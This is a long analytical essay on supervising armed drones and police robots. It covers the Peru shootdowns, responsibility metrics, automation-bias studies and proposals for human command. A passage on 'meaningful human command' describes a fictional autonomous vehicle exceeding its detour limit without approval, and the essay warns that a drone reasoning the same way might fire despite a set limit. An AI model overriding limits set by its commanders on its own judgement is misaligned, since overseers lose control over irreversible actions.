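In the hypothetical case of the Ecuadorian fishing boat, an admiral, a captain and a petty officer each had a chance to refuse the shot, and none of them did. One case can't show whether such approvals are a real check, because a careful person and a careless one may both approve. The best longer record comes from a program that ran from 1995 to 2001, in which the CIA helped Peru's air force intercept small planes that seemed to be carrying coca paste to Colombia. The rules required human approval at several stages, and investigators later compared those rules with videotapes of 14 of the program's 15 shootdowns.

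### The missionary plane

The program divided the work much as a cutter's drone and helicopter do today. Peruvian fighters had the guns but no radar or infrared sensors, so their pilots could find a plane only by sight. An American tracker plane found the target, led the fighter to it and filmed what happened. A Peruvian officer aboard the tracker relayed messages between the fighter and the ground.

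President Clinton approved the procedure in December 1994. The CIA Inspector General's *Procedures Used in Narcotics Airbridge Denial Program in Peru, 1995-2001* (2008) lists what the crews had to do:

- Try to identify the plane, if possible by checking the registration number on its tail against Peru's records and flight plans.
- Call its pilot by radio on at least two frequencies.
- If the radio failed, fly in front of the plane and use international signals, such as rocking the wings or lowering the landing gear, to tell the pilot to follow or land.
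- If the pilot ignored the signals, get permission from the regional air defense commander to fire warning shots.
- If the pilot ignored those too, get permission again before shooting to disable the plane. The commander first had to verify that the crews had completed every earlier step.

On paper, this was stricter than the Coast Guard's practice, in which an admiral clears warning shots and disabling fire together.

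On April 20, 2001, a floatplane belonging to an American Baptist mission was following the Amazon from Brazil to Iquitos, Peru, in daylight. Kevin Donaldson was flying the missionaries Jim and Veronica Bowers home with their son and infant daughter. A Peruvian officer on the ground could not find a flight plan for it, and a fighter took off to intercept the plane.

The fighter pilot saw the floatplane at 10:35. Over the next two minutes, the Peruvian officer aboard the tracker broadcast three warnings on three frequencies, one of which Peru's aviation authorities had reportedly retired about four years earlier. Nobody answered. At 10:38 the fighter pilot read the floatplane's tail number, and checking it might have cleared the plane. The officer on the ground gave permission to shoot at 10:41, three minutes before the number reached the ground.

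The tracker's American crew had doubts because the floatplane was flying straight and level into Peru, while a smuggler would more likely have tried to escape toward the border. They recommended following it, asked for more radio calls and suggested that the fighter fly in front, where Donaldson could see it. The fighter pilot made the calls but never flew in front. The tail number finally reached the ground along with a second request to shoot. The officer approved within ten seconds, too fast to have looked the number up.

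By 10:46 the Americans had noticed Donaldson was talking to the control tower at Iquitos. He told the tower that the military was there and that he didn't know what they wanted. The fighter was already firing. Two minutes later he shouted that they were killing him, and the Peruvian officer aboard the tracker told the fighter pilot to stop. Veronica Bowers and her daughter, Charity, died. Donaldson, shot in the leg, brought the burning plane down on the river.

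The U.S. Department of State's *Peru Investigation Report* (2001), from a joint inquiry with Peru, attributes the shooting to a mistaken reading of the floatplane's behavior. This explanation is correct but omits how the approvals worked. The Americans who had seen the plane doubted that it was a smuggler's, but they could not stop the shooting. The decision belonged to an officer who had not seen the plane and who approved the shooting twice, once without the plane's registration number and once with the number but no time to use it. A drone program could easily repeat this arrangement if contractors watched the video while someone elsewhere held the authority to fire.

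### The fourteen shootdowns before it

In almost a dozen congressional briefings and hearings in 2001, CIA officers described the missionary case as an aberration. It was closer to normal. The CIA Inspector General counted these failures across all 15 shootdowns:

| What the crews or commanders failed to do | Shootdowns affected |
|---|---|
| Signal visually to the plane | 15 |
| Keep to the Peruvian chain of command | 14 |
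| Allow reasonable time for the steps and a response | 10 |
| Establish that the plane was probably a trafficker's | 9 |
| Fire warning shots | 9 |

In six of the earlier cases, less than two minutes passed between the first warning and permission to shoot. On August 4, 1997, the shootdown came 90 seconds after the first radio call. Participants told investigators that most of the shootdowns had happened at night, when visual signals were impractical, but 11 of the 15 took place in daylight.

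The crews had practical reasons to skip or rush steps. A smuggler might cross the border before the fighter pilot had finished them, and shooting a plane down was often easier than making it land. Peruvian pilots also thought it dangerous to fly in front of another plane, and by 1997 the program's written procedures no longer mentioned visual signals. American crew members rushed the process at least five times, usually by encouraging the Peruvians to move to the next stage.

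The Americans had orders to monitor each interception and report any such irregularity, and they had the videotapes. After every shootdown but one, they reported full compliance. Several told investigators they believed honest reports might have ended the program.

The exception came on August 17, 1997, when the officer in charge at one base reported violations and stood by the report after a superior questioned it. Headquarters sent a team to Peru. Its co-leader learned that pilots did not always give visual signals but still concluded that the program "more than exceeded" the president's requirements. Two shootdowns that October involved many of the same violations, and officers again reported that everyone had followed procedure.

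An armed drone would also record every chase, but Peru's experience suggests that video alone doesn't restrain anyone. The people who reviewed the tapes were running the program and wanted it to continue. The CIA's lawyers were no better a check when they read the written reports, some of which claimed that crews had completed every step within a few minutes. The agency's acting general counsel later argued that lawyers are not pilots and couldn't judge how long the steps should take, but the CIA Inspector General replied that they needed only common sense to do so.

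Investigators examined only the interceptions that ended in a shootdown, not those in which a plane landed as ordered. If commanders sometimes refused permission, those refusals are missing from the count. The table is therefore good evidence that approval often failed to enforce the rules, but not of how often it prevented a shooting.

The Justice Department declined to prosecute in February 2005, after the CIA had promised serious internal consequences for anyone who had lied, and nobody went to prison. More than five years later, the agency's director announced administrative punishments for 16 current and retired officers. *CIA releases report on 2001 plane shootdown over Peru* (Dozier, 2010) reports that a senior Republican congressman found these punishments frustratingly mild. The government paid the victims $8 million in a settlement it negotiated on the CIA's assurance that the rest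 of the program had followed the rules, although an internal task force had found otherwise within a month of the shootdown.

### Immunity that depends on safeguards

The Americans in Peru had a personal interest in the procedures because federal law makes it a crime to willfully destroy a foreign civil aircraft, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or by life imprisonment or death if someone dies. In early 1994 the Defense Department stopped sharing tracking data with Peru because it feared that its own people might be criminally liable. The Justice Department confirmed in May that they could be. Congress solved the problem that fall with a law, now section 2291-4 of Title 22.

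The law, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, protects both the foreign crews that shoot and the Americans who help them. It has two conditions:

- There must be a reasonable suspicion that the plane is "primarily engaged in illicit drug trafficking."
- The president must have certified to Congress, within the past 12 months, that drug trafficking is an extraordinary threat to the country's national security and that the country has appropriate procedures to protect innocent people. These must at least include effective means of identifying and warning a plane before anyone uses force against it.

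If the conditions are met, the Americans commit no crime by assisting, and nobody can sue them or the United States for it. The U.S. Code gives this immunity only for aircraft in a foreign country's territory or airspace, so it would not cover disabling fire against a boat. Section 526, which does cover such fire, does not require anyone to certify that the Coast Guard's safeguards work.

Peru shows a weakness in using a condition of this kind as an incentive to follow the rules. The second condition requires the country to have good procedures, but it doesn't require a crew to use them on a particular day. The CIA Inspector General took the view that immunity depended on actual compliance. Officers who believed that had a reason to follow the procedures, but once they had broken them, they also had a reason to report that they hadn't.

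Until 2001 one determination could last indefinitely, and Peru's dated from December 1994. Eight months after the missionaries died, Congress required a new certification every year and an annual report on each country's procedures, including how it ensures that crews follow them. The Justice Department also tied the first condition more closely to conduct. The White House's *Continuation of U.S. Drug Interdiction Assistance to the Government of Colombia* (2005) summarizes a 2002 opinion in which the department described a set of facts that would justify reasonable suspicion. They include that the crews followed the agreed safety procedures, the pilot seemed to be avoiding detection and answered no calls, and nothing pointed to an innocent flight.

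Colombia restarted a similar program in August 2003 with a different kind of approval. *Drug Control* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, examined it. Three American safety monitors who had no part in catching smugglers followed each mission, one in the surveillance plane, one at the air force's command center in Bogotá and one in Key West. If any of them objected, the United States withdrew its people and its surveillance plane until someone resolved the problem. The monitors had their own radio channel, and a mission could not go ahead if they lost contact with each other, which had happened three times.

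The monitors used this power, objecting in ten missions by June 2005, in two of them because a crew had carried out the checklist incorrectly. GAO auditors watched the start of one mission and recordings of others, and found that the crews followed the steps. Crews may behave better when auditors are watching, but this is less of a concern with the recorded missions. The White House reported no known deaths in the program's second year. The agreement with Colombia also presumed that everyone aboard an intercepted plane was innocent. If any participant had reason to believe that innocent people were aboard, the plane no longer counted as a target.

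Presidents have renewed Colombia's certification every year since, most recently on August 4, 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of U.S. Drug Interdiction Assistance to the Government of Colombia* (2025). The next renewal would have been due by August 2026, but none appears to be public.

### A formula for human influence

Ten objections are better evidence of control than none, but they don't measure how much difference an approver makes overall. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate this and applies it to autonomous weapons. In the model, a person's share of causal responsibility is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the machine's behavior alone.

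The model measures uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If the possible outcomes x have probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that always lands on heads has an entropy of zero, because there is nothing to be uncertain about. Let Z be the outcome (the drone fires or it doesn't) and Y be everything the machine contributed. The person's share is then

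Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The score is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. A score of 0 means the machine's output determines the outcome, and a score of 1 means it doesn't help predict the outcome.

Suppose a drone's software flags half of all boats as probable smugglers, and the drone fires only at flagged boats and only with an operator's approval. The operator rejects 10 percent of flags. The outcome for an unflagged boat is certain because the drone never fires at it. The drone fires at 90 percent of flagged boats, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Since half of all boats are flagged, the uncertainty that remains once we know whether a boat was flagged averages 0.234 bits. Overall, the drone fires at 45 percent of boats, and a 45–55 split has an entropy of 0.993 bits. Dividing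 0.234 by 0.993 gives a score of about 0.24.

| Flags the operator rejects | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Total uncertainty (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 percent | 0.071 | 1.000 | 0.07 |
| 10 percent | 0.234 | 0.993 | 0.24 |
| 50 percent | 0.500 | 0.811 | 0.62 |

An operator who approves everything scores 0, even if they have a button that could stop every shot. The measure is useful mainly because it is based on what operators do with their authority rather than what the procedure allows.

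Douer and Meyer also calculated how much influence a perfectly rational operator would have. They assumed that one object in five is a real target, and that the person and the machine each observe a different property of it, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. The operator's influence depends mainly on each one's sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell targets from other objects. If both are equally sensitive, the person's share of the influence is about 40 to 60 percent. It falls below 20 percent if the machine is more than twice as sensitive, and is close to zero at three times.

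As the software improves, a sensible operator will defer to it more often and so have less influence over the outcome. A human veto can thus become a formality even when operators are diligent. The operator may still take the blame for a bad shot. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has compared this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash.

Operators can regain some influence if they disagree strongly with the software's designers about how serious a mistake would be, because they will then rely less on the software, even when it is more accurate. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the machine was three times as sensitive as the person. The person's share of the influence was under 10 percent when both set similar thresholds for firing, but rose to between 40 and 50 percent when the thresholds differed more than tenfold. A petty officer who was far more concerned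 than the programmers about hitting a fisherman would therefore have more influence over the decision to fire than one who shared their view.

### What the score leaves out

The score does not depend on whether the operator was right. An operator who rejects the 10 percent of flagged boats that turn out to be fishing boats would score 0.24, and so would one who rejects the same number at random. To tell the two operators apart, the Coast Guard would have to find out what the rejected boats were carrying, perhaps by having a drone follow them to port.

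Careful agreement also adds nothing to the score. If the software had always been right, an operator who checked every flag thoroughly before approving it would score 0, the same as one who approved without looking. The checking would still be worthwhile, since the software might one day be wrong.

The score also changes with the software's behavior, even if the operator's stays the same. An operator who rejects 10 percent of flags scores 0.24 if the software flags 50 percent of boats, but about 0.09 if it flags 5 percent. The lower figure is probably more realistic on the open ocean. An operator who rejected every flag would have no score, because the drone would never fire and the formula would divide zero by zero.

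The rate at which monitors objected in Colombia depends heavily on which cases are counted. From October 2003 to July 2005, the air force pursued about 390 suspicious radar tracks but located only 48 aircraft, according to GAO. The monitors' ten objections equal less than 3 percent of the pursuits. If all ten concerned located aircraft, they equal about a fifth of those cases.

For disabling fire, the most serious omission in Douer and Meyer's model is time. An operator in the loop, who must approve a shot, and an operator on the loop, who can veto it, can have exactly the same score because both end up choosing whether the weapon fires. Douer and Meyer conclude that the two kinds of control may differ less than people think, though they acknowledge that they left out timing. At sea the difference can be large, because a brief lapse in attention only delays a shot that needs approval but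 can make the operator miss the chance to veto one.

The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show who was responsible for the death of the man behind the engine, and a court should not use it that way. It would be more useful before anyone deployed the drone, as a warning that operators in trials had almost never changed the outcome.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

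The model assumes that operators know how reliable their software is and use its advice sensibly. But people often follow a machine when they shouldn't, which psychologists call automation bias. In later laboratory tests, Douer and Meyer found that people's actual influence mostly tracked the model's predictions. The main exception was that participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a machine that was better than they were.

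Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found both tendencies in a much larger experiment, published in 2024. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether military aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Some then received a recommendation labeled as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most.

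The participants were members of the public with minutes of practice, so the result is weak evidence about a petty officer who has watched boats for years. It may apply better to the admiral in the invented case, who saw a software rating and two still pictures. The result also suggests that a short course on AI could leave operators with just enough knowledge to be overconfident.

In another 2024 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, simulated decisions about whether to kill. Participants saw a rapid series of images with symbols that marked enemies and civilians, and then had to classify one of the images from memory. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The finding applies poorly to a slow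 pursuit, because a drone operator can zoom in or wait for the boat to turn, while the participants could not look again. It is more relevant to the last second before a shot, when somebody may have just moved behind the engine.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with advice that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced readers chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the advice was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. Because the radiologists were professionals doing their normal work, this is stronger evidence about trained operators than either of the studies of lay people. But a mammogram doesn't change while the radiologist looks at it, whereas a drone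 operator may correct a first impression when a boat turns, shows its bow or starts hauling in a net.

A drone operator may have to follow the boat, talk on the radio and watch for swimmers while checking the software. In a 1993 study of that kind of workload by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers flew a simple simulator and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it varied, apparently because they had learned not to relax. Volunteers who had only the engine to watch caught nearly all the failures. The findings probably apply well to drone operators, since a long chase involves several jobs at once and months of correct results from the software can lead people to stop checking it.

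Regular use of the software may also weaken the skill that operators need to check it. A 2025 study in Poland followed experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline. But an operator whose software always finds the boats could plausibly lose the ability to tell a smuggler's tarp from a fisherman's. In Douer and Meyer's terms, the score would fall both because the machine improved and because the person became less sensitive.

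### Whether a slow pursuit helps

Most of these experiments gave people seconds or minutes, whereas a pursuit at sea can last for hours. Police experience with face recognition suggests that more time will not solve most of the problem. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 of the 23 American police departments whose records it examined had arrested people after a software match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The Post could study only departments with detailed records, so this isn't a national rate. Detectives can usually take days to check an alibi, but in these cases they did not use the time.

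The Peruvian program also had some time to spare. The missionary plane was not trying to escape, and the Americans wanted to keep following it. The officer on the ground approved the shooting six minutes after the fighter pilot first saw the plane, because the procedure let him and nobody made him wait for the tail number.

Adding a second approver does not reliably prevent automation bias either. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulator were about as prone to it as people working alone. If an admiral and an operator both start from the same software rating, their agreement may only mean that they made the same mistake. In a separate experiment by Skitka's group, participants whom the researchers held responsible for their accuracy made fewer errors. This result supports telling each approver exactly what they will have to answer for.

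A long pursuit gives an operator who has been watching the chance to pick up information the software lacks, for example by seeing the crew haul in a line or wave at another fishing boat. In the invented case, the petty officer approved the shot within three seconds, even though the boat was 250 nautical miles from land and the drone could have flown around to the other side of the bow, where the net might not have covered the registration number.

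## Proposed ways to supervise armed police drones

An operator who takes three seconds to approve a shot does little more than agree with the software. Lawyers and military researchers have suggested other ways to divide the decision, such as keeping an officer beside the machine or having a commander set its limits before launch. Some American cities and states have also written rules for armed police robots. These approaches differ mainly in who approves the use of force, how far in advance, and what the machine does if it loses contact with that person.

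### A human partner on patrol

The most detailed scheme for police is the one Sinclair published in 2018. Its principle is that a device should be less lethal the more autonomous it is. Apart from making agencies strictly liable for some injuries, the main rules on force are:

- Robots should patrol only with a human partner. They may work separately on limited jobs, such as examining a crime scene, if a person there supervises them.
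- High-flying drones that watch a whole city, such as the Predator or Reaper, should never use force.
- A remotely piloted or "semi-autonomous" device with a human partner may use whatever force would be reasonable, including deadly force, if a person makes the decision.
- An autonomous device with a human partner may use tools meant to be less than lethal, such as Tasers and pepper spray.
- An autonomous device should not carry weapons designed exclusively for deadly force.

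A semi-autonomous device in this scheme flies itself, but a person decides whether to use force. Sinclair imagines a patrol officer who answers a domestic violence call and launches a small drone from the trunk of the car. The drone keeps the right distance from the officer by itself. A colleague at the station watches the video, controls any tools aboard, and approves any force at the moment it is used. The colleague can also ask someone at the scene about anything the camera misses.

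An autonomous device does not need a person to approve each use of force, so its human partner serves as a safeguard. Sinclair suggests letting the partner interrupt the machine and programming it to do nothing unless every condition for using force is met. The proposed rules do not cover a lost link, but a machine programmed this way should hold its fire if it loses contact with its partner.

Sinclair admits that the line between lethal and less-lethal weapons is blurred. People have died after police used Tasers on them, and American courts prefer to judge force by its circumstances, not the type of weapon. A court might find it reasonable for a very capable autonomous device to kill a dangerous suspect. Sinclair would therefore add a stricter test of whether the benefit to society outweighs the risk. This test should keep such devices out of service until the technology is mature and the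 public accepts it, though Sinclair does not explain how to measure maturity or acceptance.

### Where disabling fire fits

Sinclair wrote these rules for police inside the United States, but they are also useful for judging the Coast Guard's disabling fire, which uses a lethal weapon for a non-lethal purpose. The word "exclusively" might allow disabling fire, since armies also use .50-caliber rifles against vehicles and equipment. But Sinclair also writes that autonomous police robots should not carry firearms, which would rule out disabling fire from an autonomous drone but not from a remotely piloted one.

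It makes sense to classify the shot by its weapon, because a bullet aimed at an engine can still kill, as in the *Mohawk* case. An autonomous drone could instead use a method lower on the Coast Guard's scale of force, such as a net that fouls the propellers. Even a net carries some risk, because a boat that stops abruptly can throw its passengers, as in the *Uralde* case.

The partner rule would require an armed drone to work with a crewed boat or helicopter. A crew in a small boat close to the target could read a registration number behind the engine that the drone's camera could not see, and could pull people from the water. But a drone that always needs a partner does less to relieve the Coast Guard's shortage of ships and helicopters. A reasonable compromise would be to let the drone find and follow boats alone, but fire only after a crewed boat or helicopter has the target in sight.

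The ban on force from high-flying drones would prevent the Coast Guard from using force from its new MQ-9Bs. Sinclair justifies the ban by arguing that armed aircraft circling over American cities would make the police more like an army. That concern is weaker for drones flying hundreds of miles out at sea.

Sinclair's 2019 article on Coast Guard drones is more permissive. The two articles don't strictly conflict, because the first is about good policy and the second is about what the law permits. But anyone who accepts both should explain why a drone may fire near a smuggler off Ecuador but may not carry a gun in Ohio. The lack of bystanders at sea only partly explains the difference.

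### Limits that a commander signs before launch

A human partner can't help if the drone is out of contact. For that situation, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document in which a commander sets a machine's limits and accepts responsibility for what it does within them. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they refuse in case they later can't speak for themselves.

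The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and people who have done the job. They would rehearse the mission in simulations, slowing down events that happen too fast for a person to follow and speeding up the long hours in which nothing happens. Devitt suggests that the directive cover, among other things:

- the machine's abilities and weaknesses, and the conditions in which it may work
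- the missions it may carry out, and the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals and how much risk the commander will accept
- who is responsible for each function, including the manufacturer
- safety procedures, and the records that the machine must keep

The commander who signs the directive needs to know the drone in detail. More senior officers need to understand the main decision points, and Devitt suggests that they accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it. If the drone loses contact, it continues to operate within the directive and transmits its records when the link returns.

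For a drone pursuing go-fast boats, a directive might require two orders to stop, in English and Spanish, and five minutes for the people aboard to respond. It might forbid firing when anyone is within three meters of the engine. It would also have to state whether the drone may fire without a link to its operator. A commander writing these rules would have to quantify how much danger to the people aboard is acceptable.

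Devitt also holds commanders responsible for what the machine fails to do. One example is an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat and could help only by revealing its position. This should be easier to address in a police directive, since a coast guard has no good reason to conceal its position from people who are drowning. The directive could require the drone to stay with anyone in the water and call for a rescue.

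Devitt argues that commanders are morally responsible only if they chose freely, understood the situation and were able to act on it. A commander's signature therefore does little to establish responsibility if they did not know what they were signing. For example, a captain whose engineers had hidden the software's known errors would not have understood the situation.

### Whether anyone can plan for the scene

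One objection is that a commander can't foresee what the machine will encounter. Devitt takes this seriously because the medical model has the same problem. Illness changes quickly, and it is hard to discuss every possible change in advance. Research on care directives has often found no link between them and the outcomes that matter to patients.

Devitt answers that machines are easier to restrict than patients. A commander can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and the machine won't back out of the agreement. This only partly answers the problem, because it limits what the drone does but not what the people in the boat do. A commander would probably plan for smugglers who lie across the engines or jump overboard, since both have happened many times, but few would think of a frightened fisherman who crouches behind the engine to switch fuel tanks.

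Another difference is that a patient who signs a care directive accepts a risk to their own body, while a commander accepts one on behalf of strangers. Devitt replies that commanders still risk legal blame and lasting guilt. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they don't give the people in the boat any say.

Directives look more suitable for simpler jobs. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. The torpedo example sounds similar to disabling fire, but a smuggler's crew, unlike an enemy warship's crew in war, are not lawful targets. Devitt does not claim that any particular autonomous weapon is justified, only that any justified weapon should have a directive.

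The practice could also become less careful over time. Devitt expects militaries to build up a library of old directives, and a busy captain might simply sign a copy of the one from the last patrol, which would be close to the box-ticking that Devitt warns against.

### From human control to human command

Since the early 2010s, much of the argument about autonomous weapons has used the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) list four things that most definitions include: a trained and well-informed operator, enough time and a way to intervene, a machine that behaves predictably, and a system for holding people accountable. They note that the UN expert group on these weapons has switched to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

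One proposal would replace control of armed drones with command. Its four proponents think it makes little sense to build an autonomous machine and then require someone to watch it constantly, and an enemy can jam the constant link this requires. Their model is mission command, in which many Western armies tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. A commander would give a machine a purpose, limits and instructions on when to report back, and the machine would then choose its own actions.

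They illustrate this with a fictional story. A commander sends a wounded soldier to a field hospital in a self-driving vehicle, with orders to stay hidden and to report before taking any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around would add 7 percent. The vehicle asks permission, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander's main purpose was to save the soldier. The commander receives the request while the vehicle is on the detour and approves it.

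Hepworth and colleagues present this as the system working well. It probably is for a detour, which the captain can review afterward and reverse by turning the vehicle around. The same behavior would be alarming for gunfire, because a shot can't be undone. For example, a captain might order a drone to stop a boat before it reaches a border, but not to fire if anyone is within three meters of the engine. The link might then fail when the boat is a minute from the border and a man is two and a half meters from the engine. A drone programmed to reason like the vehicle could rank stopping the boat above the missing half meter, and fire.

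A police version would therefore need some limits that the machine may never relax, whatever the purpose of the mission. Devitt's directive is closer to this because it confines the machine to actions that people approved in advance. The newer proposal gives the machine more freedom to deal with surprises. It relies on shaping how the machine weighs its choices, and on training commanders alongside it until they know the machine's limits, rather than on predicting every event.

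The proposal also holds the military unit as a whole accountable, through its chain of command. It relies on the usual reply to the responsibility gap, which is that people decide to deploy the machine. This may be little help to a prosecutor, who needs to identify one person who was at fault.

### Dallas and San Francisco

American police have killed with a robot at least once. On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, then held out in a college building. According to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016), he negotiated with police by telephone for several hours without result. Officers then attached a pound of explosive to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the explosive, killing him.

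The police chief, David Brown, said he made the decision himself, the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018) reported. This was the most cautious form of supervision in one respect, because the most senior officer approved one use of force against one man who had already killed. If the link had failed, the bomb would presumably not have exploded. But the police were improvising, and outsiders have had little chance to check their reasons. A grand jury brought no charges in January 2018. Officials withheld the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, according to the newspaper's *No charges for Dallas officers who killed sniper during rally*. The case still appears to be the only one of its kind in the United States.

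San Francisco tried to write rules for deadly force by police robots before using it. A California law requires police to list their military-style equipment and get approval for its use. On November 29, 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police use robots for deadly force, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). Police could do so only if lives were in imminent danger and no other kind of force would work, and only a few high-ranking officers could approve it. The department had 17 working robots, and the plan was to fit them with explosives, according to IoT World Today's *San Francisco Reverses Killer Robot Ruling*.

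The board reversed itself a week later, after protests. WUSF (2022) reported that some supervisors said the public had not had enough time to discuss the idea, and that police could still send robots into dangerous places to look around. As of December 2026, the board does not appear to have revived the plan. Police in Oakland also dropped the idea of putting shotguns on robots and chose pepper spray instead, according to Fortune's *San Francisco bans killer robots week after authorizing deadly force* (2022).

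ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* argues that robots make lethal force more likely because officers can kill impersonally and from a distance. Sinclair argues the opposite, because an operator who is in no danger has time to think. Both arguments are plausible, and a single killing in Dallas can't show which is right. San Francisco's reversal is also weak evidence about disabling fire, since the city was debating a weapon for killing people.

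The public vote is the part of the California system that the Coast Guard could most usefully copy. Californians could read the proposed rule, object to it and get it changed before anyone used it. The public can't do that with the Coast Guard's manual because it is unpublished.

### North Dakota's second attempt

North Dakota's 2015 law allowed armed police drones more or less by accident. The bill was mainly about search warrants and originally banned all weapons on drones. An amendment narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, which left police free to use rubber bullets, Tasers and pepper spray, according to Route Fifty's *North Dakota* (2015). The law did not specify who could approve their use or whether a drone could fire by itself.

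Representative Rick Becker tried to ban the less-lethal weapons too. He argued that an officer should be able to look into the eyes of the person they are about to use a weapon on, which is close to Heyns's view about dignity. Prairie Public's *House rejects further limits on weaponizing drones* (2017) reported that the state House rejected his bill after another member worried that it would restrict the police too much.

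The North Dakota Legislative Assembly filled most of the gaps in April 2025, when both chambers passed *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) with no votes against it. Drones still may not carry lethal weapons. They may use less-lethal ones only if a person controls the weapon remotely and it can't activate autonomously. Before authorizing any force, a police agency must adopt a policy that names who can approve it. Other robots may use lethal weapons, also only under remote control, to deal with a dangerous object or to prevent an imminent death or serious injury. The legislature has no regular session in even-numbered years, so these rules should still be in force.

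This law lets a police robot steer itself but requires a person to fire its weapon. This is stricter than Sinclair's scheme, which would let an autonomous device use a Taser. If the link is lost, the weapon cannot fire, as with any remotely piloted gun.

North Dakota's ban on lethal weapons on police drones does not bind the Coast Guard, but a coastal state that copied it would prohibit its own police drones from firing a rifle to disable a boat. The law defines a lethal weapon as one designed to cause serious injury or death, so a rifle counts even when it is aimed at an outboard motor.

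The sponsor, Representative Jared Hendrix, had proposed stricter rules in a draft included in the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025). His draft required a supervising officer to approve deadly force unless there was no time, and made officers liable for damages if they broke the rules. Police would also have had to report any deadly force to the attorney general within 24 hours, naming everyone involved in the decision. The committee replaced his text. Police witnesses had mostly objected to the limits on surveillance in an earlier version, and a Bismarck sergeant said that getting a warrant often took two to three hours. That is a fair objection to requiring warrants, but police would write the 24-hour report after using force, so the Coast Guard could adopt the same reporting rule without slowing any pursuit.

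### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, the company that makes Tasers, has twice tried to put them on robots. In 2007, under its former name, Taser International, it joined the robot maker iRobot to develop a Taser-equipped version of a military ground robot. In June 2022, soon after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, it announced a plan for Taser drones in schools. A human operator would have decided when to fire, so a drone that lost its link to the operator would not have fired.

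Axon's outside ethics board had voted 8 to 4 only weeks earlier against even a limited trial with police, but the company announced the school plan anyway. It paused the project within days, and nine members of the ethics board resigned. Axon sells drone systems to police for surveillance but does not appear to have brought an armed drone to market by December 2026.

The ethics board's vote was only advisory, so the company could ignore it, whereas an admiral's refusal to issue a statement of no objection is binding.

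### How the designs compare

| Design | Speed | What the approver knows | Record left | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone with a human partner | A person makes each decision | The video, and what the partner can see | Video, radio traffic and the partner's account | The operator and the commander |
| Autonomous drone with less-lethal tools and a partner | As fast as the software, unless the partner interrupts | The partner sees the scene but may not know why the software acts | Video and software logs | The agency, under strict liability |
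| Advance control directive | Slow to prepare, fast after launch | The machine and the simulations, but not the particular boat | The signed directive and the machine's log | The commander who signed, and senior officers |
| Meaningful human command | Fast, with pauses to consult while the link works | The mission, and whatever the machine reports | Orders, messages and the machine's log | The commander, through the unit's chain of command |
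| Dallas, 2016 | Hours | The suspect, the building and the failed talks | Mostly withheld | The police chief |
| San Francisco's 2022 policy | Waits for a senior officer | Reports from the scene | A public policy, but no cases | The senior officer who approves |
| North Dakota's 2025 law | A person fires the weapon | Depends on the agency's policy | Paperwork for robots with lethal weapons | Whoever the agency's policy names |
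| Axon's Taser drone | A person makes each decision | The video | None, since nobody used it | The operator |

Remote control is the only one of these methods that people have used to apply force. The Dallas police used it once, against a stationary man, and the Army's 2009 sniper system hit moving targets in tests. Advance control directives and meaningful human command have not been put into practice. Neither has Sinclair's full set of rules, although police routinely use unarmed drones alongside officers. North Dakota's law is in force, but there is no public evidence that any police agency there has used an armed drone.

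Faster designs tend to leave the person who approves force knowing less about the target. In the fastest, that person gives approval before anyone has seen the boat. This might be justified against an incoming missile, but not in a pursuit that lasts for hours, unless the boat is about to cross a border. The Coast Guard could combine the better parts of these designs by issuing a directive that sets limits nobody may relax during a chase, while still requiring a person to approve fire at each boat.

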